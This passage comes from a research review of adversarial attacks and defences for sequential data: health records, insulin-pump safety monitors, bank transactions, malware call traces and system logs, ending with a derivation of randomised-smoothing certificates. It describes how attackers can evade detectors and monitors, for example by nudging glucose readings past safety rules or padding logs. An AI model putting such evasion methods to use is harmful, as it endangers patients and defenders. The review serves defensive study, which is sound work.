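Staff would have to check about 56 records to find one attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or roughly one clean record in 1,100.

The true figure for RADAR could be worse. Wang and colleagues describe thresholds that let 95% of clean records pass each test, but whether the final 95% applies to each test or to all three together is unclear. If each test flags 5% of clean records and no record is flagged twice, the combined false alarm rate is 15%. The example would then have 14,985 false alarms, and 0.6% of alarms would be real.

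Reversing the flagged predictions does not solve this. The study reports that RADAR left accuracy on clean records unchanged or slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already misclassified many of the flagged clean records. If accuracy stays the same, about half of the 4,995 reversals correct an error and the other half create one. About 2,500 patients would then get a wrong prediction because of a defence that stops 90 attacks. Wang and colleagues' explanation also suggests that the uncertainty test partly finds hard cases, which is useful but different from finding attacks.

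### Explanations as a warning sign

In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed also claim to have built the first detector that works effectively on health records, and they do not cite RADAR. Their detector uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. An attack that changes only a few entries should still alter these contributions.

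RETAIN, a recurrent model that uses attention to weight visits and the entries within them, was trained on two collections of patient records. On MIMIC-III, LAVA, the attack that changes as few features as possible, reduced the model's accuracy from 81% to 43%. On Henan-Renmin, a Chinese collection with 62 features per patient, accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. The best detector was a small network trained on SHAP values from both clean and attacked records. It correctly classified 77% of the MIMIC-III records and 81% of the Henan-Renmin records as clean or attacked.

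A detector has an advantage against attacks it has seen in training. Watson and Al Moubayed measured this on chest X-rays, where the same kind of network was at least 99% accurate against the attack it had trained on, but only 58% or 46% accurate against a different one. They didn't repeat the comparison on patient records, but offered an alternative in which an autoencoder learns only the SHAP values of clean records and a classifier then decides which reconstruction errors are suspicious. It reached 65% on MIMIC-III and 53% on Henan-Renmin. If half the test records were attacked, 53% is barely better than guessing.

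They leave to future work an attack that changes the prediction while keeping the SHAP values close to normal. Researchers at two American universities and one in China have since shown that an attacker can manipulate the explanations of a model that uses patient records, though for the opposite purpose.

### An attack on the explanation alone

Clinicians may rely on a model's explanation as well as its prediction. In *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (2023), Razmi, Lou and colleagues altered records to change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. This falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example, but it could lead a doctor to treat the wrong problem.

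The target was again RETAIN, which calculates a contribution for every measurement at every time step as part of making its prediction. The attack searches for an altered record $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \alpha\,\|\Phi(x') - \omega^{\dagger}\| + \gamma\,\|x' - x\|_1 + \beta\Big(\max_{i \ne c} z_i(x') - z_c(x')\Big)^{+} .$$

Here $\Phi(x')$ is the explanation, $\omega^{\dagger}$ is the explanation the attacker wants, $c$ is the original prediction and $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$. The last term is zero as long as the prediction stays $c$. The target explanation can come from another patient, which makes it look realistic.

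In RETAIN, the prediction and the explanation depend on the same internal values, so changing one often changes the other. Razmi and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during the search. Whenever the prediction changes, they halve $\alpha$ and double $\beta$ until it changes back, then take ten more steps to move away from the boundary between the classes. One version of the attack also requires a margin between the two class scores, so that the prediction stays confident.

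They tested the attack on the same MIMIC-III data as RADAR. RADAR caught every conventional adversarial example against RETAIN, but a much smaller, nonzero share of the attacks on explanations, which the paper reports only in a chart. The gap makes sense because two of RADAR's three tests check for a disturbed prediction, and this attack is designed to avoid disturbing it. Li Xiong, one of RADAR's designers, also co-wrote the paper that reports this test.

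As a defence, Razmi and colleagues pass each record through RADAR's autoencoder and explain the reconstruction instead of the original. The attack makes a few large changes, mostly at the latest time steps, and the autoencoder tends to smooth these out. They compared this defence with SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the record 50 times and averages the explanations. To score an attack, they count how many of the altered record's most important features match the target's and divide by how many match the original's. If six of the top ten match the target and three match the original, the ratio is 2. The autoencoder kept this ratio lower than SmoothGrad did and also did better on the two other measures.

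The comparison covers only 100 records, and the attacker did not know about the autoencoder. An informed attacker could include it in the search, as with RADAR. Denoising also has a drawback that the study doesn't measure. The doctor sees reasons that apply to the reconstructed record, which may be missing a real, sudden change. In intensive care, doctors often most need to know about such changes.

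### Choosing which patients to train on

A detector has to learn what normal readings look like, and patients differ. A glucose level that would be unusual in one person with diabetes is routine in another. If developers train on everyone, the detector may come to accept such a wide range of readings that altered ones pass as normal. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) proposed defences based on profiling risk, and Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, use risk profiles to select the patients on whom they train a detector. Their method has five steps:

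1. Attack the prediction model using each patient's data.
2. Score the impact at each time step as the squared change in the altered vital sign, multiplied by a weight from a regression.
3. Group patients whose scores follow similar courses over time, using DTW to compare them.
4. Keep the group with the lower typical score and discard the other.
5. Train the detector on the remaining patients' normal data together with adversarial examples made from it.

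The experiments cover three prediction tasks: blood glucose for 12 people with type 1 diabetes, death in hospital for 13,000 patients, and sepsis for about 40,000. In each task, the attacker changes one vital sign and keeps it within stated limits. Elnawawy and colleagues report recall (the share of altered inputs the detector catches) and precision (the share of alarms that are real).

Against a black-box attack, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% relative to training on all patients' normal data. Most of that average comes from one of the nine combinations of data set and detector. Recall rose by 89.8% when a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, was used on the mortality task. The other eight gained about 7% on average. Under FGSM, the average gain was 3.9%.

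The mortality experiment is also a poor test of whether a trained detector is worth having. The attack set patients' pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats a minute, although the highest rate in the data was 130. A fixed alarm for any rate above 130 would catch every such change, with no false alarms on the recorded data.

MAD-GAN, a detector based on a generative network, already had the highest recall on the glucose and mortality tasks when trained on all patients' normal data, and ROAST only matched that recall. Under FGSM, MAD-GAN's precision was 0.9996 with or without ROAST. ROAST's benefit for this detector was a shorter training time, which fell from 29 minutes to 7 on the glucose data. But simulating the attacks for the 12 patients took about five hours, so a developer would have to retrain the detector 14 times before saving any time.

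The other detectors were much less precise. Under FGSM, the support vector machine's precision was 0.54. The precision of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.60 to 0.39 with ROAST. Precision depends on the share of altered inputs in the test. If a test contains equal numbers of clean and altered readings, a detector with 70% recall and 54% precision raises a false alarm on about 60% of the clean ones. At that rate, the wearer of a glucose sensor that reports every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would get about 170 false alarms daily.

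The high false alarm rates are partly due to the detectors' settings. Elnawawy and colleagues configured the detectors on the assumption that half of the training data was anomalous. That fits the ROAST training sets, where half of the examples are adversarial, but they used the same setting for the baseline, which was trained only on normal data.

Leaving the patients who are easiest to attack out of training could leave them unprotected. Elnawawy and colleagues checked this by averaging recall over all data sets, four attacks and five detectors. Recall for the excluded group rose from 0.65 to 0.71, close to the 0.72 for the group that ROAST trained on. This is reassuring, but the detectors still missed more than a quarter of the altered inputs.

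It is less clear that the score measures vulnerability. When the attacker changes only one vital sign, the regression weight is the same for everyone and cannot affect the grouping. The grouping then depends only on how much the attack changed the reading, regardless of the effect on the prediction. In the glucose data, at least two of the three selected patients were also hard to attack, so the score may still pick up something useful, but three patients are too few to settle the question.

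PGD was the hardest attack to detect, with average recall of 0.62 for ROAST and 0.65 for detectors trained on all patients and adversarial examples. Even these attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who tries to fool the model and the detector together could lower recall, particularly for neural network detectors.

### Monitors for insulin delivery

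An artificial pancreas measures a patient's glucose and sets an insulin pump accordingly. A wrong dose can do harm within hours, so some designs add a safety monitor that checks each command before the pump carries it out. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tests whether medical knowledge makes such monitors harder to fool.

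They wrote 12 rules that describe unsafe commands. One rule, for example, treats any command other than stopping insulin as unsafe when glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. During training, the monitor pays a penalty whenever its answer disagrees with the rules:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,\big| y_t - I_t \big| ,$$

where $y_t$ is the monitor's answer at time $t$, $I_t$ is 1 if any rule marks the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. The monitor needs no adversarial examples for this training.

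The tests used two simulators with 20 patient profiles in all. Zhou and colleagues trained an LSTM, which uses the last 30 minutes of data, and a simpler network, each with and without the rules. In one example, FGSM changed an ordinary monitor's answer from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with almost 100%. FGSM changed a smaller share of answers when the networks were trained with the rules, with a reduction of up to 54.2% on average. The reduction for random noise was up to 22.2%.

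According to the abstract, the F1 scores stayed high, but the LSTM's score on clean data fell from 0.93 to 0.86 in one simulator and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the other. The simpler network's score rose from 0.89 to 0.91 and from 0.71 to 0.82. The rules alone scored only 0.73 and 0.56, so they work better as guidance for a trained model than as a replacement for one.

The main measure of robustness would also give a perfect score to a monitor that always answered "safe", because its answer would never change. The F1 scores under attack, which Zhou and colleagues give in charts, rule out this extreme case and also favour the monitors trained with rules. White-box attacks on the ordinary LSTM did about twice as much damage as black-box ones, so there is no sign of gradient masking in that model. But FGSM takes only one step, and Zhou and colleagues did not test PGD or an attack designed around the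 rules, so the 54.2% describes resistance to a weak attacker.

Such an attacker could get around the rules because they depend on the same readings as the monitor. If a patient's true glucose is 66 and the attacker changes the reading to 74, the command no longer breaks the rule about levels below 70. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control would improve the defence much more.

Other work on the artificial pancreas includes *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), which combines medical knowledge with data to limit the hazards themselves. This could help even when a detector fails. *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* simulates a severe sensor failure and subtle, prolonged changes to the glucose readings, and finds that a controller that learned its dosing policy by reinforcement learning may be vulnerable. *On the Security of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas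 Systems* (2026) updates that analysis.

### Combinations without a tested defence

These defences came from five searches, three on arXiv and two on the open web. The searches covered health-record defences since 2020, recent work on clinical time series, detection across several types of data, and monitors for the artificial pancreas. They did not include PubMed, and none was specifically for defences of sepsis alerts or pretrained record models. Work they missed may fill some of the gaps below.

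| Defence | Test data | What the attack changed | Attack fitted to the defence | Tested at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | MIMIC-III, with gaps filled in | Measured and filled-in values | Penalty on distance only | No |
| Watson and Al Moubayed | Two collections, with a separate model for each | A few features of the record | No | No |
| Razmi and colleagues, denoising | MIMIC-III, 100 records | Values, to alter the explanation | No | No |
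| ROAST | Glucose, mortality and sepsis data | One vital sign | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, training with rules | Two simulators | Glucose data and insulin commands | FGSM only | No, simulation only |

The RADAR and denoising experiments are flawed in how they handle **missing values**. Both use data in which software has filled each gap with an average. A patient whose potassium was measured twice in 48 hours may then have 48 potassium values, and the attack can change all of them. A real attacker could change only the two measurements but could also add or delete tests, which none of the attacks on these defences did. Attackers can also exploit the pattern of which values are missing. Elnawawy and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joe and colleagues of a backdoor attack that does this in health records. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training.

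**Irregular sampling** raises the same issue for dates and times. RADAR uses data on an hourly grid, and the attacks on ROAST change values but not their timestamps. An attacker might instead report a true laboratory result six hours late. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) already uses the time structure of MIMIC-III records to make attacks more efficient.

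Records that combine diagnosis codes with measurements could help a defender, because an attacker would have to keep the two consistent. For example, a record that lists severe kidney failure alongside normal kidney test results should be checked. The closest published idea is MATCH, which Wang (2022) presents alongside RADAR in *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*. MATCH looks for disagreement between different types of data about the same patient. None of the defences in the table applies such a check to diagnosis codes and measurements, and none was tested against the code substitutions of Ye and colleagues or Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues.

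A detector could perform worse at **external hospitals** even without an attack. Its thresholds reflect what is normal where its developers trained it, and another hospital may order different tests, use other equipment and treat sicker patients. If the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 10% at the new hospital, the earlier example would produce 9,990 false alarms for the same 90 attacks. Watson and Al Moubayed used two collections but did not test a detector from one on the other. *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation* (2021) uses adversarial examples to adapt record models to new settings rather than to resist attacks.

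Razmi and colleagues note that developers often keep models pretrained on patient records private because the training data are sensitive. This makes white-box attacks harder, but it also prevents independent researchers from finding weaknesses before attackers do.

Of these studies, only ROAST covers sepsis alerts. On its sepsis data, the nearest-neighbour detector caught more than 99% of the black-box attacks regardless of which patients it was trained on, so the test was too easy to separate good detectors from bad ones.

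## Experiments on event logs and other categorical sequences

Diagnosis codes, bank purchases and program calls are symbols, so an attacker can't change one slightly and has to replace it, delete it or insert another. The most thorough test of defences for such data, a 2019 study of malware, ran an adaptive attack against every defence it compared, and each defence stopped fewer than half of the attacks.

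### From gradients to edits

*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker can't make a small numerical change to a program call, such as changing WriteFile() to WriteFile() plus 0.001. The attacker can take a gradient step on the call's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, but then has to round the result to a real call.

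Suppose a model represents "review" as (1, 0) and "approve" as (0, 1). A gradient step of 0.2 towards "approve" gives (0.8, 0.2), and the nearest symbol is still "review". A step of 0.6 gives (0.4, 0.6), which rounds to "approve". But the gradient describes the model's response to small steps, so it may not accurately predict the effect of such a large one. Attackers therefore use gradients to find promising edits and then run the model to see which ones work.

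They can also skip the gradient and try every edit. A trace of 10 events, each of 20 possible types, has $10 \times 19 = 190$ neighbours that differ by one substitution. The number with exactly two substitutions is

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 19^2 = 45 \times 361 = 16{,}245 .$$

One insertion gives another 210 distinct traces, and one deletion gives at most 10. A computer can check all of these quickly, and if none of the 190 substitutions changes the model's answer, the model is provably robust to one substitution on that trace. This soon becomes impractical for longer sequences. A window of 140 calls with 314 possible types has 43,820 variants with one substitution and about 953 million with exactly two. At 10,000 windows a second, checking the variants with one substitution takes about four seconds, and checking those with two takes more than a day.

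Most of these neighbours could never occur. A program can't close a network socket that it hasn't opened, and a malicious program that loses a necessary call stops working. Attacks on malware detectors therefore mostly add calls and leave the original ones in place.

### Business-process traces

Companies and hospitals log the steps of each case they handle, such as a loan application, and use models to predict how the case will end. In *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders*, Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) attacked four kinds of outcome predictor on 11 prediction tasks. Three tasks use a Dutch lender's loan applications, five use building permits from Dutch municipalities, and three use the hospital stays of 782 patients with symptoms of sepsis. The predictors' average area under the curve ranged from 0.80 to 0.85.

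The simplest attacks replace the last event, three events or all events. The three-event attack places an activity only at positions where it already occurs in the log. This rules out some impossible traces, but not all, because each activity can be normal for its position even when the order as a whole is impossible.

Other attacks use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a trace into a short code and generates a similar trace from it. Stevens and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each outcome, so that a generated trace should look like a real case with that outcome. Some of these attacks edit the trace before passing it through the autoencoder. Another, latent sampling, encodes the unedited trace, adds random variation to the code and decodes the result. The table shows how often each attack changed a correct prediction, with the average number of edits between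 the original and final traces in brackets.

| Attack | Loans | Building permits | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the last event | 14% (1) | 3% (1) | 24% (1) |
| Replace three events | 12% (3) | 6% (3) | 28% (3) |
| Replace the last event, then reconstruct | 66% (31) | 38% (24) | 33% (7) |
| Latent sampling | 66% (31) | 38% (24) | 48% (10) |

The attacks that look strongest use the autoencoder, which replaces most of the trace. The original loan traces averaged about 31 events, so 31 edits leave little of them. Latent sampling succeeds just as often on loans and permits as the attack that begins with a deliberate edit, so the autoencoder's rewriting, rather than the deliberate edit, must cause most of the changed predictions.

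The study also gives no baseline for these success rates. If a model misclassifies 25% of ordinary cases, swapping each correctly classified trace for a different real trace with the same outcome would "succeed" about 25% of the time, without any adversarial examples. Some of the 66% may be ordinary error of this kind. The single-event results are better evidence of a weakness, especially on the sepsis data, where replacing one event out of about 13 changed nearly a quarter of the correct predictions. But nobody checked that the replacement left the patient's true outcome equally likely, and Stevens and colleagues describe the sepsis results as volatile.

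The benchmark tests no defence. Stevens and colleagues say that one of their earlier papers explored such attacks as a way to make models more robust, and they leave open whether to train on each kind of attack separately or on a mixture. Training on traces from the autoencoder would mostly add synthetic cases to the data. This might improve accuracy on unattacked traces, but it gives no reason to expect protection against an attacker who searches for the single most harmful edit.

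### Purchases added to a bank record

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) built attacks that add new purchases to a customer's transaction history, because bank customers can't change past transactions. This makes their threat model more realistic than most in this literature. The true label, such as the customer's age, is also more likely to stay correct, because two extra purchases don't change it.

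The models predict a customer's age group (in two data sets), whether the customer will leave the bank, or whether they will default on a loan. Each transaction has a code for the type of merchant and an amount. In the black-box attacks, the attacker trains a substitute model on 35% of the data, and the bank trains its own on the other 65%. This setup gives the attacker thousands of other customers' histories, which few real attackers could collect.

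Concat FGSM adds random transactions to the end of the record, takes an FGSM step on each one's embedding, and switches it to the nearest real code. Sampling Fool hides some existing transactions, fills the gaps with plausible ones from a language model trained on transactions, and keeps the most harmful of many attempts. Fursov and colleagues also trained detectors to separate real records from attacked ones. The table covers GRU models, a type of recurrent network.

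| Data | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged: black-box Concat FGSM | White-box Concat FGSM | Detector accuracy: Concat FGSM | Detector accuracy: Sampling Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first set | 56% | 47% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Age, second set | 66% | 19% | 5% | 99.5% | 62% |
| Client leaving | 67% | 46% | 35% | 99% | 66% |
| Loan default | 86% | 44% | 14% | 100% | 42% |

The paper states that changing about two transactions fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. In these black-box tests, attacks reached that rate only on the second age set. Knowing the model's design also helped the attacker on that set. Concat FGSM left 80% of predictions unchanged when the bank used an LSTM and the attacker a convolutional network, compared with 19% when the designs matched. On the first age set, the mismatched attack did more damage than the matched one.

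The amount spent had little effect. Adding a single transaction changed at least 80% of the model's predictions on the first age dataset under every spending limit from 300 to 100,000, so its predictions depended mainly on merchant codes.

The detectors find Concat FGSM easily because it keeps adding the same few codes. On the first age set, it used only 8% of the available codes, and only 11% of its additions were types of purchase the customer had already made. An informed attacker could avoid this pattern by choosing from the customer's usual merchants. Fursov and colleagues didn't test that attack, but they did test adding transactions drawn from the language model. The detectors recognised 97% to 99.8% of these records correctly, but only after training on examples of the attack.

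Sampling Fool is much harder to detect, and detectors perform close to chance on two data sets. But a customer couldn't carry out this attack, because it replaces old transactions, about 13 per record on the first age data set. Someone with access to the bank's database could, but might find it simpler to change the bank's decision directly.

For adversarial training, Fursov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on attacked records with their correct labels. About 15,000 of these records were enough to make the model resist most of the attacks on the second age set, which has only 6,886 customers, but Sampling Fool still worked. The researchers present the results in a chart and don't say whether they recomputed the attacks against the retrained model. *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) later turned the problem into a competition on financial transaction models.

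### Events with irregular times

A marked temporal point process models events that occur at irregular times. It uses the history so far to estimate how likely an event is at each moment and which type, or mark, the event will have. An attacker can change the events' types, times or order.

Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, measure an altered sequence by adding up the changes in time and the mismatched types:

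$$D = \sum_i \Big[ \big|(t'_i - t'_1) - (t_i - t_1)\big| + \rho \, \mathbb{1}[c'_i \neq c_i] \Big],$$

where $t_i$ and $c_i$ are the time and type of event $i$, a prime marks the altered sequence, and $\rho$ sets the price of a mismatched type. Suppose events A, B and C occur at hours 0, 5 and 6. Delaying all three by 100 hours costs nothing, because the gaps stay the same. Delaying only B by two hours puts it after C, so the sequence becomes A at 0, C at 6 and B at 7. The times in the second and third places each differ by one hour, and both types differ, so the distance is $2 + 2\rho$.

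This jump is awkward for gradient methods, and trying every order is impractical because even 10 events can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The attack, PERMTPP, works in two stages. First, a network scores each possible move of an event to a new position. The attack repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the score table until each adds up to one, which produces a blend of different orders. This blend changes smoothly, so it has a usable gradient. A second network then shifts the event times, with a penalty for disturbing the chosen order. The published description includes no step that turns the blend back into one definite order before the test, so some test inputs may contain mixtures of event types that could not appear in a real log.

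Chakraborty and colleagues tested PERMTPP on shopping, social-media, electricity and health data, using a Transformer as the target. They also trained models on examples from three other attacks: PGD, MI-FGSM and RTS-D (which comes from work on forecasting). The next table gives the percentage of event types the model predicted correctly under white-box attack.

| Training | Shopping: clean | PGD | PERMTPP | Health: clean | PGD | PERMTPP |
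|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 42.6 |
| PGD examples | 46.3 | 42.0 | 18.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 40.8 |
| MI-FGSM examples | 46.5 | 42.1 | 19.9 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| RTS-D examples | 47.1 | 44.0 | 21.1 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 49.1 |

On the shopping data, training on PGD examples protects the model almost fully against PGD, raising accuracy under attack from 18.4% to 42.0%, but the same model is only 18.6% accurate under PERMTPP. On the health data, the PGD-trained model is slightly less accurate under PERMTPP than a model with no defence.

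PGD was also a weak baseline here. On the shopping data, it improved the model's predictions of event times, lowering the error from 0.973 to 0.708. In a chart for the same data, training on PERMTPP's examples gave the best accuracy for event types, but the model was tested against the same attack. The paper presents PERMTPP as the first attack on these models, although *Designing an attack-defense game* had already cited an earlier one, "Adversarial attacks on deep temporal point process".

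### Program calls

Security software can run a suspicious program in isolation and classify it by the calls it makes to the operating system. Rosenberg and colleagues compared six kinds of defence for recurrent networks that do this. Their dataset has 500,000 files, half of them malware. The main model reads windows of 140 calls and was 91.8% accurate. The attacks could only insert calls, up to 93 per window. Without a defence, almost every attack that used gradients to choose the calls succeeded, compared with 23% of attacks that inserted calls at random.

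The defence that Rosenberg and colleagues favour, sequence squeezing, merges calls with similar meanings:

1. It learns an embedding for each call from the traces, so that calls used in similar ways have similar vectors.
2. It merges the closest pair of calls or groups, and repeats this until the 314 types have become 157.
3. It replaces every call in a group with the group's most central member.
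4. It runs the model on both the original and the merged sequence, and raises an alarm if the two scores differ by more than 0.18, the largest gap in the training data.

For example, Windows has two versions of the call that sends a web request, HttpSendRequestA and HttpSendRequestW. Malware uses the first more often, so an attacker may switch to the second. Squeezing treats both as the first, which undoes the switch.

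The table gives the percentage of altered malware that each defence caught, either by raising an alarm or by classifying it as malicious.

| Defence | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 87.0 | 48.6 | 38.8 | 90.8 | Two predictions per window |
| Nine models on overlapping windows | 86.3 | 56.8 | 22.7 | 92.3 | Nine times the training and prediction |
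| Alarm on runs of calls seen only in attacks | 75.4 | 75.4 | 11.7 | 91.8 | Attack examples needed |
| Use the nearest training sequence | 88.8 | 56.1 | 11.7 | 87.9 | Search of the training set |
| Use the nearest generated sequence | 50.5 | 57.4 | 13.2 | 64.6 | Two generators to train, 400 sequences to produce |
| Adversarial training | 48.3 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 91.8 | Attack examples and retraining |

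According to the abstract, the defences reduced the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%, but those figures match only the white-box attack that ignores the defence. When the attacker knows about squeezing, 61% of the altered malware evades detection. That attack stopped after ten rounds, and a longer search might succeed more often.

The adaptive attack on adversarial training is just the ordinary white-box attack run on the retrained model. Recomputing it lowered the share of attacks caught from 48.3% to 11.2%. Several of the time-series and forecasting studies in earlier sections may have skipped this step, and their gains could shrink just as much. However, the adversarial training baseline was weak because Rosenberg and colleagues prepared all 14,000 training examples in advance.

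Squeezing also reduces performance on clean data more than Rosenberg and colleagues suggest. Half the test set is malware, so their published accuracies and false alarm rates imply that missed malware rose from about 15.5% to 17.4%, but they describe the loss as 0.1 points more false alarms. Merging the call types further, to a third of the original number, grouped unrelated calls and lowered accuracy by 7%.

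Squeezing caught attacks in 2019 that consisted entirely of insertions, so Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025) overstate its weakness when they argue, in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, that it can't deal with inserted harmless calls. Their defence looks for short runs of calls that serve one purpose, such as "open, read, close" for reading a file. It learns from unaltered programs which runs best separate malware from harmless software, finds those runs in a new sequence even when other calls interrupt them, and discards everything else. If an attacker turns "open, write, rename" into "open, getpid, write, getpid, rename", the filter recovers the original three calls. Transformers then classify the runs and the relations between them.

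Zhan and colleagues report that this method beat sequence squeezing, adversarial training and the generator-based defence, but they assume an attacker who can only query the model. An attacker who knew the method could insert complete harmless runs, such as opening, reading and closing an ordinary file, and the filter would keep them. The second stage of the model is meant to handle such large changes, but testing this would require an attack designed to make them. The method also compares runs by Euclidean distance, which makes sense only if similar calls have similar vectors. If calls are represented by arbitrary code numbers, the method will treat calls 3 and 4 as similar just because their numbers are close.

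### Network and system logs

Network intrusion detectors often take numerical summaries of traffic as input, such as the length of a connection. *TEAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack in which an autoencoder alters only the values that the intrusion doesn't depend on. On two standard datasets, NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017, recurrent detectors misclassified more than 96.68% of attack traffic in most categories.

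A recurrent model carries information forward, so an altered record can also affect how it classifies the next, unaltered one. This raised the misclassification rate for later attack traffic by up to 95.57%. A defender who removes a suspicious record should therefore also clear the model's memory of it. Even if the alteration preserves the intrusion's essential values, real traffic may be unable to produce the resulting record. For example, if a record lists duration, total bytes and bytes per second, the three must still agree.

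System logs record what computers and their software do, and anomaly detectors search them for faults and intrusions. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) cites two papers on attacks against these detectors, one of them from 2021. Yet two evaluations from 2026 assume that the logs are genuine. One of them, *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), tests six detector configurations on two public log collections, HDFS and BGL, and leaves evasion and tampering to a later extension.

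*NLLog* (2026) excludes attackers who alter logs or suppress logging, but it measures evasion by padding. Its detector represents a session by a weighted average of its log lines, so an attacker can dilute the average by adding normal-looking lines. With equal weights, 5 suspicious lines in a session of 10 make up half of the average, but only 5% after the attacker adds 90 normal lines. NLLog weights rare lines more heavily, which makes padding less efficient but doesn't remove the weakness.

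*NLLog* does reduce a second risk, that an attacker gradually changes which lines the detector treats as rare. It calculates the weights once from a clean period and freezes them. This takes little computation, but the operator must know that the period is clean, and the weights become outdated as the software changes. Padding at the time of the attack remains the greater threat, according to the paper. Scoring short stretches of a session separately might limit this threat, though an attacker could then spread out the suspicious lines.

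### Carrying these defences over to hospital visits

Squeezing is the easiest of these defences to adapt to coded visits, because medical coding systems already group related diagnoses. The main attack by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, replaces a diagnosis code only with another from the same category. If a model used one merged code per category, the altered and original records would be identical, and the attack would fail. Merging codes would do much less against the attack by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, which also adds and deletes codes. The model would also lose detail, such as the difference between lower back pain and a neck disorder.

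Training on records with added events also suits medical claims, since a billing clerk may be able to add codes to the next claim but not to old ones. But keeping the original label is harder to justify than in banking, because a record with an added heart attack describes a sicker patient. A model trained to ignore such additions might also ignore real heart attacks. Filtering out events that don't belong to a familiar group has a similar risk, because an isolated code may be the first sign of a new disease.

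None of the studies above tested a defence on diagnosis codes. Rosenberg and colleagues left other fields to future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tried squeezing on hospital visits. The closest evidence comes from the health data that Chakraborty and colleagues used, for which they cite a 1986 trial in patients with severe heart failure. Those sequences have only five event types, whereas diagnosis coding systems have thousands of codes, many too rare for a model to learn a reliable embedding.

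## Proofs and certificates of robustness

Randomised smoothing, the best-established way to obtain a certificate, measures changes by Euclidean distance, which is poorly suited to sequences. Researchers have designed two certificates specifically for time series, but the published derivations of both contain mistakes.

### Deriving the smoothing guarantee

Take a model $f$ that chooses between classes A and B. The smoothed model returns the majority vote of $f$ over many copies of the input, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every entry. Let $p$ be the share of votes for A on the original input $x$, and suppose $p > 1/2$.

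An attacker now adds a perturbation $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The proof asks how far A's share can fall if nothing is known about $f$ except $p$:

1. Moving the cloud makes points far out in the direction of $\delta$ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely.
2. The worst possible model therefore answers B at exactly the points that gain most, which are those beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.
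3. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. For A to have a share of $p$, the boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse.
4. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by the length of $\delta$, which leaves A with a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

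This stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the vote share from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and showed that the vote share alone cannot certify a larger radius. The theorem makes no assumptions about $f$, so it applies to recurrent networks and Transformers as well as convolutional networks. It guarantees only that the voted answer stays the same. That answer may still be wrong, and the answers of $f$ itself may still change.

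The defender has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies and use a cautious lower limit. If the classifier assigns 900 of 1,000 copies to A, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if it assigns all 1,000 copies to A, the radius can't exceed about $2.46\sigma$, or 1.23 in this example. With 100,000 copies, all assigned to A, the maximum is about 1.9, an increase of only about half for a hundred times the computation.

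Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, and certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card. At a radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of the photographs, with a clean accuracy of 67%. A radius of 3 required more noise, and the certified share fell to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%.

### Why length weakens the guarantee

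The formula for $R$ doesn't contain the length of the series, so the same 0.64 has to cover the whole recording. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 3,000 samples, the guarantee covers only

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{3{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

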